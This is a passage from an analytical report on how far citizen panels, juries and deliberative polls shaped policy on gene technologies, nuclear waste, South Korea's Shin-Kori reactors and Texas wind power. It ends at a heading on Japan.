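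The government then asked for a public dialogue on the ethical, social and regulatory issues, to contribute to the HFEA's advice to the health secretary (UK Government, *Government to seek public views on changing the law to find cures*, 2012). The HFEA ran the exercise from June to December 2012, combining deliberative workshops with other kinds of consultation. Watermeyer and Rowe evaluated it independently in *Mitochondria Replacement Consultation* (2013). The HFEA concluded that there was "general support" for the technique, provided that it was safe enough to offer as treatment and took place within a regulatory framework (quoted in Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council recommendations*).

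Scientists reviewed the techniques in parallel with the public dialogue. In December 2012 the health secretary asked for an update on the science in anticipation of the dialogue's results (HFEA, 2013). The expert panel reported in March 2013 that it still had no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but that there was too little research to recommend one technique over the other. It wanted further experiments and long-term monitoring of any children born. In June the government announced that it would go ahead with draft regulations. Its consultation document, *Mitochondrial donation consultation*, cites both the findings of the public exercise and the views of the expert panel as grounds for the decision. The panel reviewed the science again in 2014, and the regulations followed in 2015.

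The two kinds of advice dealt with different questions. Scientists could estimate the risks to a child, but they had no special authority to say whether it was acceptable for a child to inherit DNA from a third person, which was the subject of the dialogue. Participants' support also depended on the technique being safe enough, and they needed the expert panel to tell them whether it was. HFEA's *Third scientific review* (2014) treats the dialogue on ethics and public attitudes as a separate input from its own work on safety and efficacy.

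It is harder to say whether the dialogue changed the outcome. The order of events is certain here, unlike in Denmark, and the government named the dialogue in an official document as a basis for its decision. But ministers have good reasons to cite public support for something they want to do, and this government probably did want to do it. When it commissioned the dialogue, its announcement already included a description of the discovery as potentially life-saving. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, had examined the ethics in a 2012 report and later noted that the draft regulations echoed many of its recommendations. The public's conditions, safety and regulation, were ones that any health minister would have wanted anyway.

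The dialogue's most plausible role was to test whether the government could go ahead with changing the law. The government had said it was vital to listen to the public before considering a change, so a clearly hostile result would have made it awkward to continue, at least for a while. The favourable result let it proceed and gave members of Parliament some reassurance that voters would not be outraged. If that is right, the dialogue could have changed the government's decision, although it did not.

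### Biobanks in British Columbia

Other exercises aimed to change an institution's rules rather than national law. A biobank is a large collection of human tissue that researchers keep for future studies, often with the donors' medical histories. Donors have to consent, but when they donate, nobody knows what all the studies will be. The options range from asking donors again for each project to asking once for broad permission, and the choice affects how much control donors have and how much research costs.

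Researchers at the University of British Columbia ran two deliberations on biobanking, which Burgess, O'Doherty and Secko describe in *Human tissue biobanking in B.C*. The first, in April and May 2007, covered biobanking in the province in general. In *Informed consent in biobank research*, Secko, Preto and colleagues used it to examine consent. They present the deliberation as a response to a weakness in earlier consultations, most of which tried to inform and reassure people instead of asking for their considered views.

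The second, in Vancouver in 2009, was closer to an actual decision. O'Doherty, Hawkins and Burgess (2012) explain in *Involving citizens in the ethics of biobank research* that the organisers had refined the method so that participants could contribute to the practice and governance of biobanks. The change was sensible, because a manager can use advice on how staff should ask for consent when writing a consent form, but can do little with a discussion of whether biobanks are acceptable in principle.

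Few published accounts describe what public involvement has changed in biobanks anywhere, and they disagree. Some report better accountability or recruitment, while others conclude that involvement made no difference or lent legitimacy to what the organisers had already decided. The British Columbia events are good evidence that members of the public can work through a technical question about consent, but the evidence so far doesn't show that these events changed the rules.

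### Sequencing newborn babies

The British public dialogue on newborn screening had a commissioner that was preparing to act. Newborn screening tests babies for a set of serious conditions. Whole genome sequencing reads nearly all of a baby's DNA and could find many more, including some that may never cause symptoms. In September 2020 Genomics England, a state-owned company, and the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the NHS on screening, commissioned the dialogue to explore what using sequencing in newborn screening would mean for the NHS and society, a question set out in the committee's *Implications of whole genome sequencing for newborn screening (executive summary)* (2021). According to the committee's *Whole genome sequencing and newborn screening* (2021), 133 people took part, and an oversight group that included patient organisations, clinicians, geneticists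 and policy makers guided the project.

Genomics England reported that participants broadly supported the use of sequencing, but expected proper planning, with enough resources, investment and safeguards, and wanted the public to stay involved. These conditions are general enough that a programme could meet most of them in many ways.

Genomics England did take up the last one. Its plan, *Newborn Genomes Programme* (2021), was published the same year, has a subtitle about "continuing the conversation", and refers to the dialogue. It includes a comment welcoming the time set aside to think about equity of access and support for families. More engagement followed on the most important question for the programme's research project, the Generation Study, which was what conditions it should look for.

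Between September 2021 and February 2022, a working group drafted five principles for choosing the conditions. Its members had clinical, scientific, ethical and policy backgrounds, and some were patients or members of the public. Genomics England then ran a second phase of engagement, described in its *Establishing principles for feeding back results to families*. The study can therefore be traced back to the 2021 dialogue, but through at least two further groups, one of which had a good deal of expertise. If a final principle resembles something the 133 participants said, it could have come from them or from a geneticist on the working group who thought the same.

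The dialogue's clearest contribution was probably to the process. Participants asked for continued public involvement, and the programme continued to involve the public. But the organisation that commissioned the dialogue did so before it had designed its study, so it was likely to consult people again anyway. It also never asked participants to choose between launching the study and abandoning it.

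### Editing the DNA of embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo that will become a child, so that the child's descendants can inherit the change. In September 2022, a citizens' jury met in the UK for four days to consider it. Wellcome Connecting Science, part of the Wellcome Genome Campus, commissioned the jury, and the participation charity Involve led the facilitation and wrote up the recommendations (Wellcome Connecting Science, *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing*, 2023).

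All the jurors had personal experience of inherited genetic conditions. Genetic Alliance UK recruited them, and the organisers aimed for a broad demographic mix within that group, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023). The organisers deliberately chose patients to learn what they thought, since they understand living with such a condition in a way that a random sample mostly doesn't. Their vote can't be taken to represent the country's views, because they have more to gain from a treatment than most people, and some may also have more reason to worry about a society that tries to remove conditions like theirs.

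According to the Kavli Centre, a partner in the project, the jurors were asked whether there are *any* circumstances in which a UK government should *consider* changing the law to let scientists intentionally edit the genomes of embryos to address serious genetic conditions. Of the 21 jurors, 17 voted yes and 4 voted no.

The 81 per cent majority is less decisive than it sounds, because the question was easy to say yes to. A juror could think the technique far too dangerous today, want it only for one or two fatal diseases, and still believe that a government should consider the matter some day. An article on GMWatch made this objection when Wellcome announced that the jury had voted in favour of editing human embryos to treat serious conditions. The site opposes genetic modification, but it is right about the wording. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Citizens jury votes for government to begin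 serious discussion* describes the vote more accurately.

The jury also made 15 recommendations, mostly about transparency, inclusivity and equal access to treatment. These are a better guide than the vote to what jurors would want from a law. The organisers planned to share them with policy makers, but no part of government had commissioned the jury or agreed to respond to it. Its documented results are therefore a report, a film and an independent evaluation, not a change in the law, and they give no grounds for attributing any later shift in policy to the jury.

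The Dutch public dialogue on editing the DNA of embryos had a closer connection to government. Article 24 of the Netherlands' Embryo Act prohibits heritable changes to the DNA of human germ cells used to start a pregnancy. The coalition agreement then in force required a public dialogue before any decision on amending the Act, according to Rathenau Instituut's *In gesprek over het aanpassen van erfelijk DNA van embryo's* (2019). A consortium of eleven organisations held 27 moderated dialogues between October 2019 and October 2020, as *The DNA dialogue* (2021) describes. The dialogues had no single panel that voted, and they reached health professionals and young people as well as the general public. They used animated scenarios of future societies with and without the technology.

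Rathenau Instituut's *The DNA-dialogue* reports that most participants found the technology acceptable, but only for preventing serious heritable diseases, under strict conditions and without damage to important social values. A small group found it unacceptable in principle. The majority's view is quite close to the British jury's, although most of the participants had less at stake than the jurors.

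The dialogue mattered more formally than the jury because the government had promised to wait for it before deciding on the Act. Once it had taken place, the promise no longer prevented a decision, but this effect was procedural and did not itself change Article 24. A government could use the participants' conditions as a starting point for an amendment, or as reasons to keep the prohibition until someone can meet them.

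National rules on gene technology have limited reach because patients and clinics can cross borders. In *Science*, Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed a global citizens' assembly. Its members would meet for a week or more, hear experts and advocates, deliberate in small groups and in plenary, and write a report. They could start by considering whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing. Because there is no world parliament to act on the report, the assembly would have to persuade national governments and international bodies.

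The organisers were still looking for partners and money at the time, according to CRISPR Medicine News' *Genome editing must be democratised say leading scientists and practitioners*. They had already recruited several partners, including the Danish Board of Technology and the Wellcome Genome Campus. Involve's *UK citizens' jury on genome editing* describes the British jury as part of the wider process leading to the global assembly, so the proposal helped bring about at least one national exercise. This has affected how people discuss genome editing, but not yet how any country regulates it.

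## What did citizen panels change in nuclear waste policy?

A citizens' jury in South Australia helped end a government plan to import nuclear waste, a bigger and more visible effect than any of the gene technology panels had. In France, Canada, Britain and South Korea, the waste already existed, so panels mostly had a say in how to store or bury it. Their influence is harder to isolate.

The most difficult waste is used fuel from power reactors. Parts of it need to be isolated for at least 100,000 years, according to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission (2016). Most countries that have used fuel store it temporarily and plan to bury it in a deep geological repository, a network of tunnels several hundred metres down in stable rock.

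### South Australia's plan to import waste

South Australia's Labor government set up the royal commission, an independent inquiry, in March 2015 under Kevin Scarce, a retired admiral and former state governor. The commission found that a nuclear power station would not be commercially viable under existing market rules. Taking other countries' waste looked more promising, since those with reactors might pay a great deal to get rid of their used fuel. In May 2016 the commission recommended that the state pursue a publicly owned facility to store and dispose of this waste.

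The commission estimated that the facility would earn over A$100 billion more than it cost during its 120-year life, or A$51 billion after discounting future sums at 4 per cent a year. In February, it had tentatively put revenue at more than A$257 billion and costs at A$145 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Waste disposal offers opportunity to South Australia*. To earn this, the state would have had to take 138,000 tonnes of used fuel, about 13 per cent of the projected world total, according to SBS's *SA nuclear inquiry backs waste dump*.

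The commission said the project needed public consent, both across the state and in whichever community hosted it. The project also needed the support of both major parties, because client countries would want to know that the policy would survive a change of government.

### The two juries

The newDemocracy Foundation, a research group, designed the consultation around two citizens' juries, which the company democracyCo ran. For the first, newDemocracy posted invitations to 25,000 randomly chosen households, received 1,121 registrations and drew a stratified panel of about 50, according to Participedia's *Get to Know Nuclear* (2016). The jurors met for four days in June and July 2016 to decide which parts of the commission's report "everyone needs to discuss". They chose safety, trust, consent and economics.

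Carson, newDemocracy's research director, reports in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* that the 52 participants were very satisfied. She attributes this partly to the small group and partly to a question that didn't require them to take sides.

A government agency then took the four themes to 120 places around the state. The second jury, which included some members of the first, met on three weekends in October and November. The organisers planned for 350 people, and 328 took part. The jurors had to say under what circumstances, "if any", the state could "pursue the opportunity to store and dispose of nuclear waste from other countries".

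On 6 November the jurors gave the premier, Jay Weatherill, a report in which two thirds of them rejected the idea "under any circumstances". The other third would have pursued it further on certain conditions, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*.

The majority did not believe the economic forecast. The commission had relied on one consultancy report. A journalist quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign organisation, pointed out that two of the report's authors were the president and vice-president of a group that promotes international waste facilities. Barbara Pocock, one of the economists who criticised the forecast, complained that nobody had peer-reviewed the analysis, but Manning (2016), in *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury*, writes that a panel of economics professors had. Manning, a political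 scientist, gave evidence to the jury and wanted the state to keep investigating.

Jurors also doubted that the state government could build and run such a facility competently, and some suspected that the consultation was designed to manufacture their consent. They gave a lot of weight to Aboriginal opposition, writing that the government should accept that the Elders "have said NO". Carson believes that only four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous, so this support for Aboriginal objections came largely from other South Australians. Weatherill later called that support one of the most positive outcomes of the process.

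The jury's report hardly mentioned safety. The convenors, Jenke and Lawson, infer in *OPINION IS KING* that the 14 witnesses on safety had resolved most of the jurors' fears, and they quote one juror who said so. That may be right, but jurors who already had three good reasons to say no also didn't need to add safety as a fourth.

### How the plan ended

Five days after the verdict, the leader of the opposition Liberal Party, Steven Marshall, said he would not support further investigation of the plan. InDaily's *DUMPED* (2016) reports that he called the jury's decision the "death knell", although he had consistently derided the jury process. The Nick Xenophon Team, a smaller party, also came out against the plan.

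Weatherill did not immediately accept the jury's verdict. In his formal response, in Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016), he contrasted it with a survey of 4,000 people, in which 43 per cent supported pursuing a waste facility and 37 per cent opposed it. He concluded that only a referendum could establish consent, and promised that, if the plan went ahead, the local Aboriginal community would have a final veto over a facility on its land. But he told members the same day, in Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Waste* (2016), that there would be no referendum until both parties supported one. That was unlikely, since the Liberals had just made the issue an election battleground.

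The survey found less opposition than the jury did. In three rounds of telephone interviews for the same consultation, 53 per cent opposed the proposal and 31 per cent supported it, according to WISE International. The difference may come from the wording, since it is easier to agree to pursue an idea than to accept the waste. Among people who had an opinion, 63 per cent were against, close to the jury's two thirds. The jury may therefore have confirmed what the public already thought and given better reasons for it.

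In June 2017 Weatherill told a public meeting that the plan was dead. He said it had no prospect of working without support from both parties, and that Labor would not revive the plan if it won the next election, according to InDaily's *There's no foreseeable opportunity for this*.

The law left the question more open. A 2000 state law prohibited public spending to encourage a nuclear waste facility, but Parliament added an exemption for consultation in 2016. In the Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Waste Storage Facility (Prohibition) (Public Money) Amendment Bill* (2017), Mark Parnell of the Greens proposed removing the exemption, arguing that any government could otherwise spend public money on reopening the debate. He calculated that the state had already spent over A$13 million.

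### How much did the jury cause?

Weatherill did not treat the verdict as binding. If the Liberals had stayed neutral, he might well have overruled the jury, as governments have done with many other panels, and pressed on towards a referendum. The loss of cross-party support stopped the plan, so the jury's influence depends largely on whether it changed the Liberals' position.

Marshall's testimony is not very strong evidence that it did. He had reason to credit the jury because it had humiliated his opponent, whom he described as "absolutely smacked in the face". He also gave other reasons, including the financial risk and the A$600 million to A$800 million that taxpayers might have to spend before a final decision. Comments by Nigel McBride, the head of the business group Business SA, are more useful because he wanted the project and had nothing to gain from exaggerating the jury's authority.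 He told InDaily that "between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead". But he also said that the Liberals had never fully backed the plan and that it had always been a long shot.

The plan had several other problems. About 3,000 people had protested against it in Adelaide in October. Consultants working for a parliamentary committee judged the commission's price assumptions "overly optimistic" and found little support for its assumption that the state would win half the available market. Their review is dated 11 November, the day Marshall withdrew his support, but the jury had already given its verdict, so the review is unlikely to have influenced the jurors. In December, energy companies in Taiwan, one of the likelier customers, said they would not help pay for the facility and would send no waste until it opened.

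The jury therefore probably helped cause the plan's collapse in November 2016, since it gave the Liberals an excellent opportunity to abandon the plan and made it hard for Weatherill to claim public consent. Without the jury, the state might have spent another year or two, and a good deal more money, on further studies, but it is much less likely that it would now be importing used fuel.

### The complaints about the second jury

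Critics on both sides thought the second jury had gone wrong. The official advisory board that oversaw the consultation called the jury's scale "unprecedented" and said this had "proved problematic", according to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016). newDemocracy had suggested the large jury because it wanted a broad cross-section of the state. Its executive director, Iain Walker, told InDaily that he did not strongly disagree with the board's criticisms, and that groups of 350 have "a different social dynamic" from groups of 50.

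Some jurors began wearing red dots on their name tags to show that they would vote no. Carson calls this a nightmare because it showed everyone else that these jurors would not change their minds, and newDemocracy noted about 30 comments from people who felt intimidated. The minority report suggested that the invitations were partly to blame, since the organisers had announced the question before asking for volunteers. Manning likewise argues that people who loathe nuclear power are more willing to give up three weekends than people who don't much mind it.

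Carson replies that recruitment was still remarkably free of bias, with about 5 per cent of jurors holding strong views, much as in the general population. That would be around 16 people. Removing 16 opponents would have reduced the majority only from 66 to 64 per cent, so they can't have decided the vote alone. They could still have influenced it by pressuring others and helping to choose the witnesses.

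The choice of witnesses caused the most bitter argument. Jurors received short biographies of 160 possible witnesses, drawn up by a group of 12 organisations. By Manning's count, five of the organisations opposed the plan and only a couple supported it. On the second day jurors added another 40 names without biographies, and each juror then voted with five stickers. The vote selected no economist who could explain the commission's financial modelling. The economist Mike Young, who had chaired the commission's advisory committee on the subject, eventually got 12 minutes in a separate session, while economists who opposed the plan had over 100 minutes across the day.

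Several jurors complained about the opposite problem. In InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016), the architect Brett Aylen said he felt "a little bit manipulated" when democracyCo added witnesses the jury hadn't voted for. Emma Lawson, democracyCo's chief executive, replied that she had added only three, to fill gaps in subjects jurors had asked about, and that this was standard practice. McBride defended her at the time, saying democracyCo had done "a very, very good job in the circumstances", but after the vote went against the proposal, he described the jury's report as rushed and the process as heavily skewed.

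The organisers accept the criticism of the timetable. The government allowed six months for a consultation that Carson thinks needed two years. Sessions on both days of each weekend left little time for reading, and one that ran late on the fifth day cut into the time for drafting the report. She would now prefer seven local juries of 40 to 50 people, meeting separately before coming together. She also criticises the government's publicity material, much of which seemed to promote the plan. Jurors brought it along as proof that ministers had already decided, so the government caused some of the distrust in their report.

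These faults are a good reason not to treat the vote as a precise measure of informed opinion. But the telephone surveys and the size of the majority weaken the case that a better-run jury would have said yes.

### France and the pilot phase at Cigéo

France had already chosen deep disposal in principle when it consulted the public about Cigéo, a repository planned about 500 metres down in clay near the village of Bure. In 2013 the national commission for public debate planned public meetings, but opponents shouted down the first ones and it cancelled the rest. The commission then added a citizens' conference, in which 17 lay people spent three weekends learning about the project and questioning experts.

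The panel published its opinion in February 2014. It thought the timetable was too rushed and wanted tests under real conditions before the country committed itself, but it did not reject the repository. The debate commission's report followed within days and recommended a pilot stage.

Andra, the public agency responsible for the waste, replied that May. It agreed to start with an industrial pilot phase, relax the timetable and review the operating plan regularly with the public. In July 2016 Parliament made the pilot phase a legal requirement. The phase must test the repository's safety and show that operators can retrieve the waste. Andra must report on the results, and the government must present a further bill on reversibility before the safety regulator can authorise full operation.

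The panel's opinion led unusually clearly to an act of parliament, and Andra presented the pilot phase as a response to the debate. But the 17 citizens were not alone in asking for it. Experts, including the state's own institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, had also argued for a slower approach with more evidence, and Andra would have found it hard to ignore them. The panel probably strengthened a case that specialists were already making. It also showed that people with no stake in the argument could reach the same view, which mattered after the public meetings had failed.

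### Canada's phased plan

Canada's Nuclear Fuel Waste Act of 2002 required the nuclear industry to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO). The NWMO had to compare three options for used fuel: burying it deep in the rock of the Canadian Shield, leaving it at the reactor sites, or moving it to one central storage site.

In early 2004 a think tank, Canadian Policy Research Networks, held a national dialogue for the NWMO. The 462 participants, recruited to resemble the population, met in day-long sessions in 12 cities. They discussed what a good solution would have to achieve rather than choosing between the options, and they put safety first. They also wanted the present generation to take responsibility for the waste but leave later generations free to use better knowledge.

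In its final recommendation, in 2005, the NWMO proposed a fourth option, Adaptive Phased Management. The used fuel would eventually go to a deep repository, but in stages, possibly with shallow underground storage along the way. Operators would monitor the fuel and be able to retrieve it for a long time. The federal government adopted the plan in June 2007. In November 2024 the NWMO selected a site in north-western Ontario, after the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had each agreed to proceed.

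The plan matches what participants wanted, and it wasn't one of the NWMO's original options. However, the NWMO also held separate discussions with Indigenous peoples, specialists and people living near reactors, and a 1998 federal review had already concluded that the earlier plan for deep burial lacked public support. The NWMO would therefore probably have looked for something more gradual anyway. The dialogue may have affected how flexible the plan is, but it can only have influenced the choice of site very indirectly.

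### Britain's consensus conference and committee panels

British policy was in disarray when a consensus conference on radioactive waste met in May 1999. Two years earlier, the government had refused to let Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste company, build an underground laboratory near Sellafield, the site that holds most of the country's waste. The conference's lay panel concluded that the waste should go underground, but that people should be able to monitor and retrieve it.

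It is hard to credit the panel with much of what followed, because a House of Lords committee had recommended phased underground disposal two months earlier, and the government's next step, in 2001, was another consultation.

In 2003 ministers appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management to compare all the options again. The committee consulted four citizens' panels, along with interest groups, people living near nuclear sites and specialists who scored each option. In 2006 it recommended deep disposal, with secure storage until a repository was ready. It also recommended choosing a site only where the community was willing. The government accepted the main recommendations that autumn.

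The citizens' panels contributed to the committee's judgement but did not produce their own plan, so no separate recommendation can be traced into policy. Finding a community willing to host a site turned out to be the hard part. Cumbria County Council withdrew from the search in January 2013, and the government had to design a new process.

### The disputed panel at Wolseong

South Korea held a deliberative poll on two unfinished reactors in 2017 and used a similar method in 2020 for the Wolseong nuclear plant. The plant's dry store for used fuel was filling up, and without more space its reactors would eventually have had to shut down. A government-appointed committee brought together 145 residents of Gyeongju, the city where the plant stands, to consider expanding the store. In July, 81 per cent of them supported the expansion. The operator began construction the following month.

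The decision came soon after the panel's result and matched it exactly, but the process had been disputed before the result appeared. The committee's chairman resigned in June, saying that the process could not be fair. Opponents argued that the panel contained too few sceptics, particularly from the villages closest to the plant. The organisers had also left out the neighbouring city of Ulsan, although some of its districts are closer to the reactors than much of Gyeongju is. Residents of one such district, Buk-gu, held an unofficial vote, and an overwhelming majority rejected the extension.

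The nuclear safety regulator had already licensed the extension in January, and a refusal would have threatened the plant's output, so the authorities had strong reasons to build it anyway. The favourable result mostly removed an obstacle, as in the British dialogue on mitochondrial donation. The argument over who sat on the panel made the result weaker evidence of local consent.

### Asking whether and asking how

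The South Australian jurors were asked under what circumstances, "if any", the state could take nuclear waste, and those two words let them refuse altogether. The waste belonged to other countries, so by refusing, the state would lose only forecast benefits that most jurors didn't believe in. If French citizens had rejected the Cigéo repository, however, their own country's waste would have stayed in surface stores until somebody proposed something else.

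Commissioners also find it easier to accept advice on how to proceed than advice not to. A pilot phase delayed Andra's project but let it continue, and it gave the agency an answer to its critics. Weatherill could not accept his jury's verdict without giving up the plan, so he looked for other evidence of what the public wanted. Recommendations about how to build something will therefore tend to be adopted more often, even if the panels that made them had less effect on what the government did.

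A panel asked only how to build a repository can't consent for the people who will live near it. In Canada, 462 participants each spent a day helping to describe an acceptable plan, and it took another twenty years to find a town and a First Nation willing to host the repository.

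## What followed deliberative polls on nuclear reactors and wind power?

In 2017 South Korea's government asked a few hundred randomly chosen citizens whether it should finish building two nuclear reactors. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned to cancel them but promised to respect the citizens' answer. They voted to finish the reactors, and he accepted the result. Electricity companies in Texas in the 1990s and the Japanese government in 2012 also held deliberative polls before making energy decisions, though neither committed as firmly to following the results.

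### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

Moon took office in May 2017 and said the next month that he would cancel plans for new reactors and close existing ones after 40 years of operation. Shin-Kori 5 and 6, near Busan, were the difficult case because the state-run operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), had already begun work on them. Jang (2017), in *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate*, puts the project at 28.8 per cent complete overall, with about $1.4 billion spent but only 10.4 per cent of construction done. Supporters stressed the reactors' modern safety features, while opponents objected to putting any reactors in such a densely populated area.

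After a public outcry, Moon said he would look for a "social consensus". KHNP suspended work for three months from July and expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. During the pause, a government-appointed committee of nine ran a deliberative poll.

The committee first surveyed 20,006 people by telephone, in a sample that matched the population by region, sex and age. Participedia reports that 5,981 of them were willing to take part. The committee drew 500 of these volunteers at random, with quotas for sex, age and whether they wanted to resume construction, wanted to stop it or were undecided. The opinion quota guarded against the self-selection that critics saw in South Australia's second jury. Of the 500, 478 came to the orientation in September and 471 finished.

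Participants received a 70-page book in which each side had written a chapter. Half the copies had these two chapters in reverse order, so that neither side always came last. Experts checked the numerical claims but not the other arguments. Participants also had online lectures from both sides, and then met in Cheonan from 13 to 15 October for four rounds of presentations, small-group discussions and questions.

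The committee asked about construction in three of its four surveys, leaving the question out of the second, at the orientation.

| Opinion on construction | First survey | Third survey (start of forum) | Fourth survey (end of forum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 36.6% | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| Stop | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| Resume, as a share of those with an opinion | 57% | 59% | 59% |

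In the last survey, the committee then asked everyone to choose a side, and 59.5 per cent chose to resume and 40.5 per cent to stop.

Support for resuming rose by more than 20 points, and support for stopping rose by about 12. Among people who had decided, the balance hardly moved. Some may have switched in each direction without changing the net figures, but discarding the "don't knows" from the first survey would have given a prediction within three points of the result. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, likewise found that the main change over the three days was undecided people choosing to resume. Views on the stability and cost of the electricity supply were related to people's choices, while concern about electricity bills made little difference.

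The poll therefore did not convert a sceptical public, but it was still politically useful. A president could hardly have settled the dispute with 37 per cent support for one side. By the end, nearly everyone had a view, and the majority was well outside the margin of error.

Some commentators complained that halting construction before the vote pressured participants to cancel the project. If it did, the pressure wasn't enough to make them cancel it. Participants themselves complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to discuss a topic, especially when they had to spend part of it agreeing on a question for the experts.

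### Did the poll decide the matter?

Aju Daily reported at the time that Moon had promised to respect whatever the committee recommended. Kim and colleagues likewise describe a promise to follow the result, not merely consult it. On 22 October, two days after the committee announced the result, Moon said the government would "quickly resume" construction and asked supporters of his election pledge to accept this, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

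The evidence that this poll influenced policy is stronger than the evidence for any of the Berlin recommendations. The government had planned to cancel the reactors and then decided not to, and the president gave the poll as his reason when he had nothing obvious to gain from exaggerating its importance.

Moon may, however, have wanted a way out of his pledge. He had already retreated from it when he announced the consultation, and cancelling the reactors would have meant writing off the money spent and angering people who expected jobs from the project. Without a poll he might have resumed construction anyway, a little later and with more embarrassment. But he had also committed himself to accepting a vote to stop. If 59.5 per cent had voted that way, it is hard to see how he could have gone on building, so the reactors' future did depend on the participants' vote.

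### The vote for less nuclear power

In the same survey, 53.2 per cent of participants wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5 per cent wanted to keep it at the current level and 9.7 per cent wanted to expand it. So at least some of the people who voted to finish two reactors also wanted less nuclear power in the long run.

The two views are compatible. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, argues that participants cared most about safety but probably judged that the country could not switch to renewable energy straight away. On that view, it made sense to finish the reactors KHNP had started and reduce nuclear power later. Isozaki criticises the Japanese press for reporting the vote as a rejection of Moon's whole policy.

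Moon used the second finding to defend the rest of his programme. He ruled out any other new reactors and said he still aimed to close Wolsong 1, an older one. Jang thought the finding would give the gradual phase-out some legitimacy at home. But Moon had announced most of this programme in June, before the committee existed, so the match between the finding and his policy is a case of congruence. The support was also vaguer than he needed, because "reduce" can mean anything from a slightly smaller share of nuclear power to none. And 45 per cent had chosen to keep the same amount or increase it.

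Campaigners for an energy transition took little comfort from the outcome. In The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, a supporter of Moon's pledge called the decision to resume construction "ridiculous" because the number of reactors would rise under a president who wanted to phase them out.

The phase-out was planned to take 45 years but lasted about five. President Yoon Suk-yeol scrapped it in 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Operating permit issued for South Korea's Saeul 3*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Shin Hanul 3 and 4, two reactors that Moon's government had dropped, received construction permits in September 2024.

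Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, is keener on renewables (Energy Connects, *South Korea Clears Way for New Nuclear Reactor to Start in 2026*, 2025), but he has not brought back the phase-out. In January 2026 his government confirmed plans for two more large reactors, and in June KHNP chose Yeongdeok, on the east coast, as the site (World Nuclear News, *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build*, 2026). Reactors are also no longer limited to 40 years. In October the regulator allowed Kori 3 and 4, which had reached that age and stopped running, to operate for another ten years (World Nuclear News, *Korea's Kori 3 and 4 set for restarts in 2027*, 2026).

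Shin-Kori 5 and 6 are now called Saeul 3 and 4. Saeul 3 started a sustained chain reaction on 12 April 2026, and KHNP planned to begin commercial operation in the second half of the year (World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Korea's Saeul plant starts up*). On 6 September, the operator manually shut it down during a test run to repair a steam leak, with no unusual radiation (정, 2026, *새울 3호기 시운전 중에 증기누설, 원자로 수동정지⋯안전 이상 없나*). KHNP expected Saeul 4 to follow in late 2026. The original dates were March 2021 and March 2022, so the three-month pause for the poll accounts for very little of the delay.

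### Wind power in Texas

The Texas polls are credited with starting the largest wind industry of any American state. In the mid-1990s the state's electricity companies were regional monopolies. Regulators required them to file integrated resource plans, which set out how a company would meet future demand, and to consult customers while preparing the plans. Eight companies did this between 1996 and 1998 through deliberative polls, most of which involved about 200 of the company's own customers. Members of the Public Utility Commission, which would rule on the plans, came to answer questions.

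Averaged over the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay more on their monthly bills for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent, the figure that supporters of the method usually quote. But in the first three polls, the share who wanted their company to turn to renewables *first* fell from about two thirds to about a third or less. Many participants had come to prefer energy conservation, which they had barely considered before. By the end of the weekend, they wanted a mixture and were willing to pay a little for the renewable part.

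Survey respondents can also easily overstate what they would pay, because they don't have to pay it. When companies offer customers a more expensive green tariff, usually only a small minority sign up. The polls were better evidence that customers would put up with a small charge if everyone had to pay it.

The companies acted on the results by adding renewables and conservation to their plans, and some signed contracts to buy power from the state's first large wind farms. By the end of 1999 Texas had a little under 200 megawatts of wind power, which on a windy day could produce about as much as a small conventional power station. The case that the polls influenced the companies is strongest here, because the companies had shown little interest in wind before, had to justify their plans to regulators who had watched the polls, and could now say that their customers wanted wind power.

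In 1999 the state legislature opened the retail electricity market to competition, which ended the planning system that had led to the polls. The same law required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2009. Pat Wood, who chaired the commission, credited the polls with showing politicians that the public would support this. His testimony is useful evidence because he was closely involved, but environmental groups and wind developers also lobbied for the requirement, and the governor, George W. Bush, liked wind power. Several other states adopted similar requirements in the late 1990s without holding deliberative polls. The polls probably made the requirement easier to pass, but it may well have passed without them.

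Crediting the polls with Texas's whole wind industry is much harder to justify. From 1992 the federal government gave wind farm owners a tax credit for every unit of electricity they sold in a farm's first ten years, and construction in Texas tended to rise before the credit was due to expire and fall afterward. Developers added about 900 megawatts in 2001, when the credit was due to lapse at the end of the year, and almost nothing in 2002. The state's renewable energy requirement applied in both years, so it can't explain the difference.

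Developers then met the 2,000-megawatt target about four years early, which suggests that they were building because it was profitable and would have passed the target anyway. West Texas is very windy and has plenty of open land, but it is far from the big cities, so the state approved about $7 billion of transmission lines under a 2005 law, which were finished around the end of 2013. Most of the growth in Texas wind power came after that law. Oklahoma and Kansas had no comparable series of polls, but they are also windy, had the same tax credit, and now get a larger share of their electricity from wind than Texas does.

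The polls therefore contributed to the first wind farms and perhaps to the 1999 requirement, which gave developers an early start. But Texas would almost certainly have had a large wind industry without the polls.

### Japan after Fukushima

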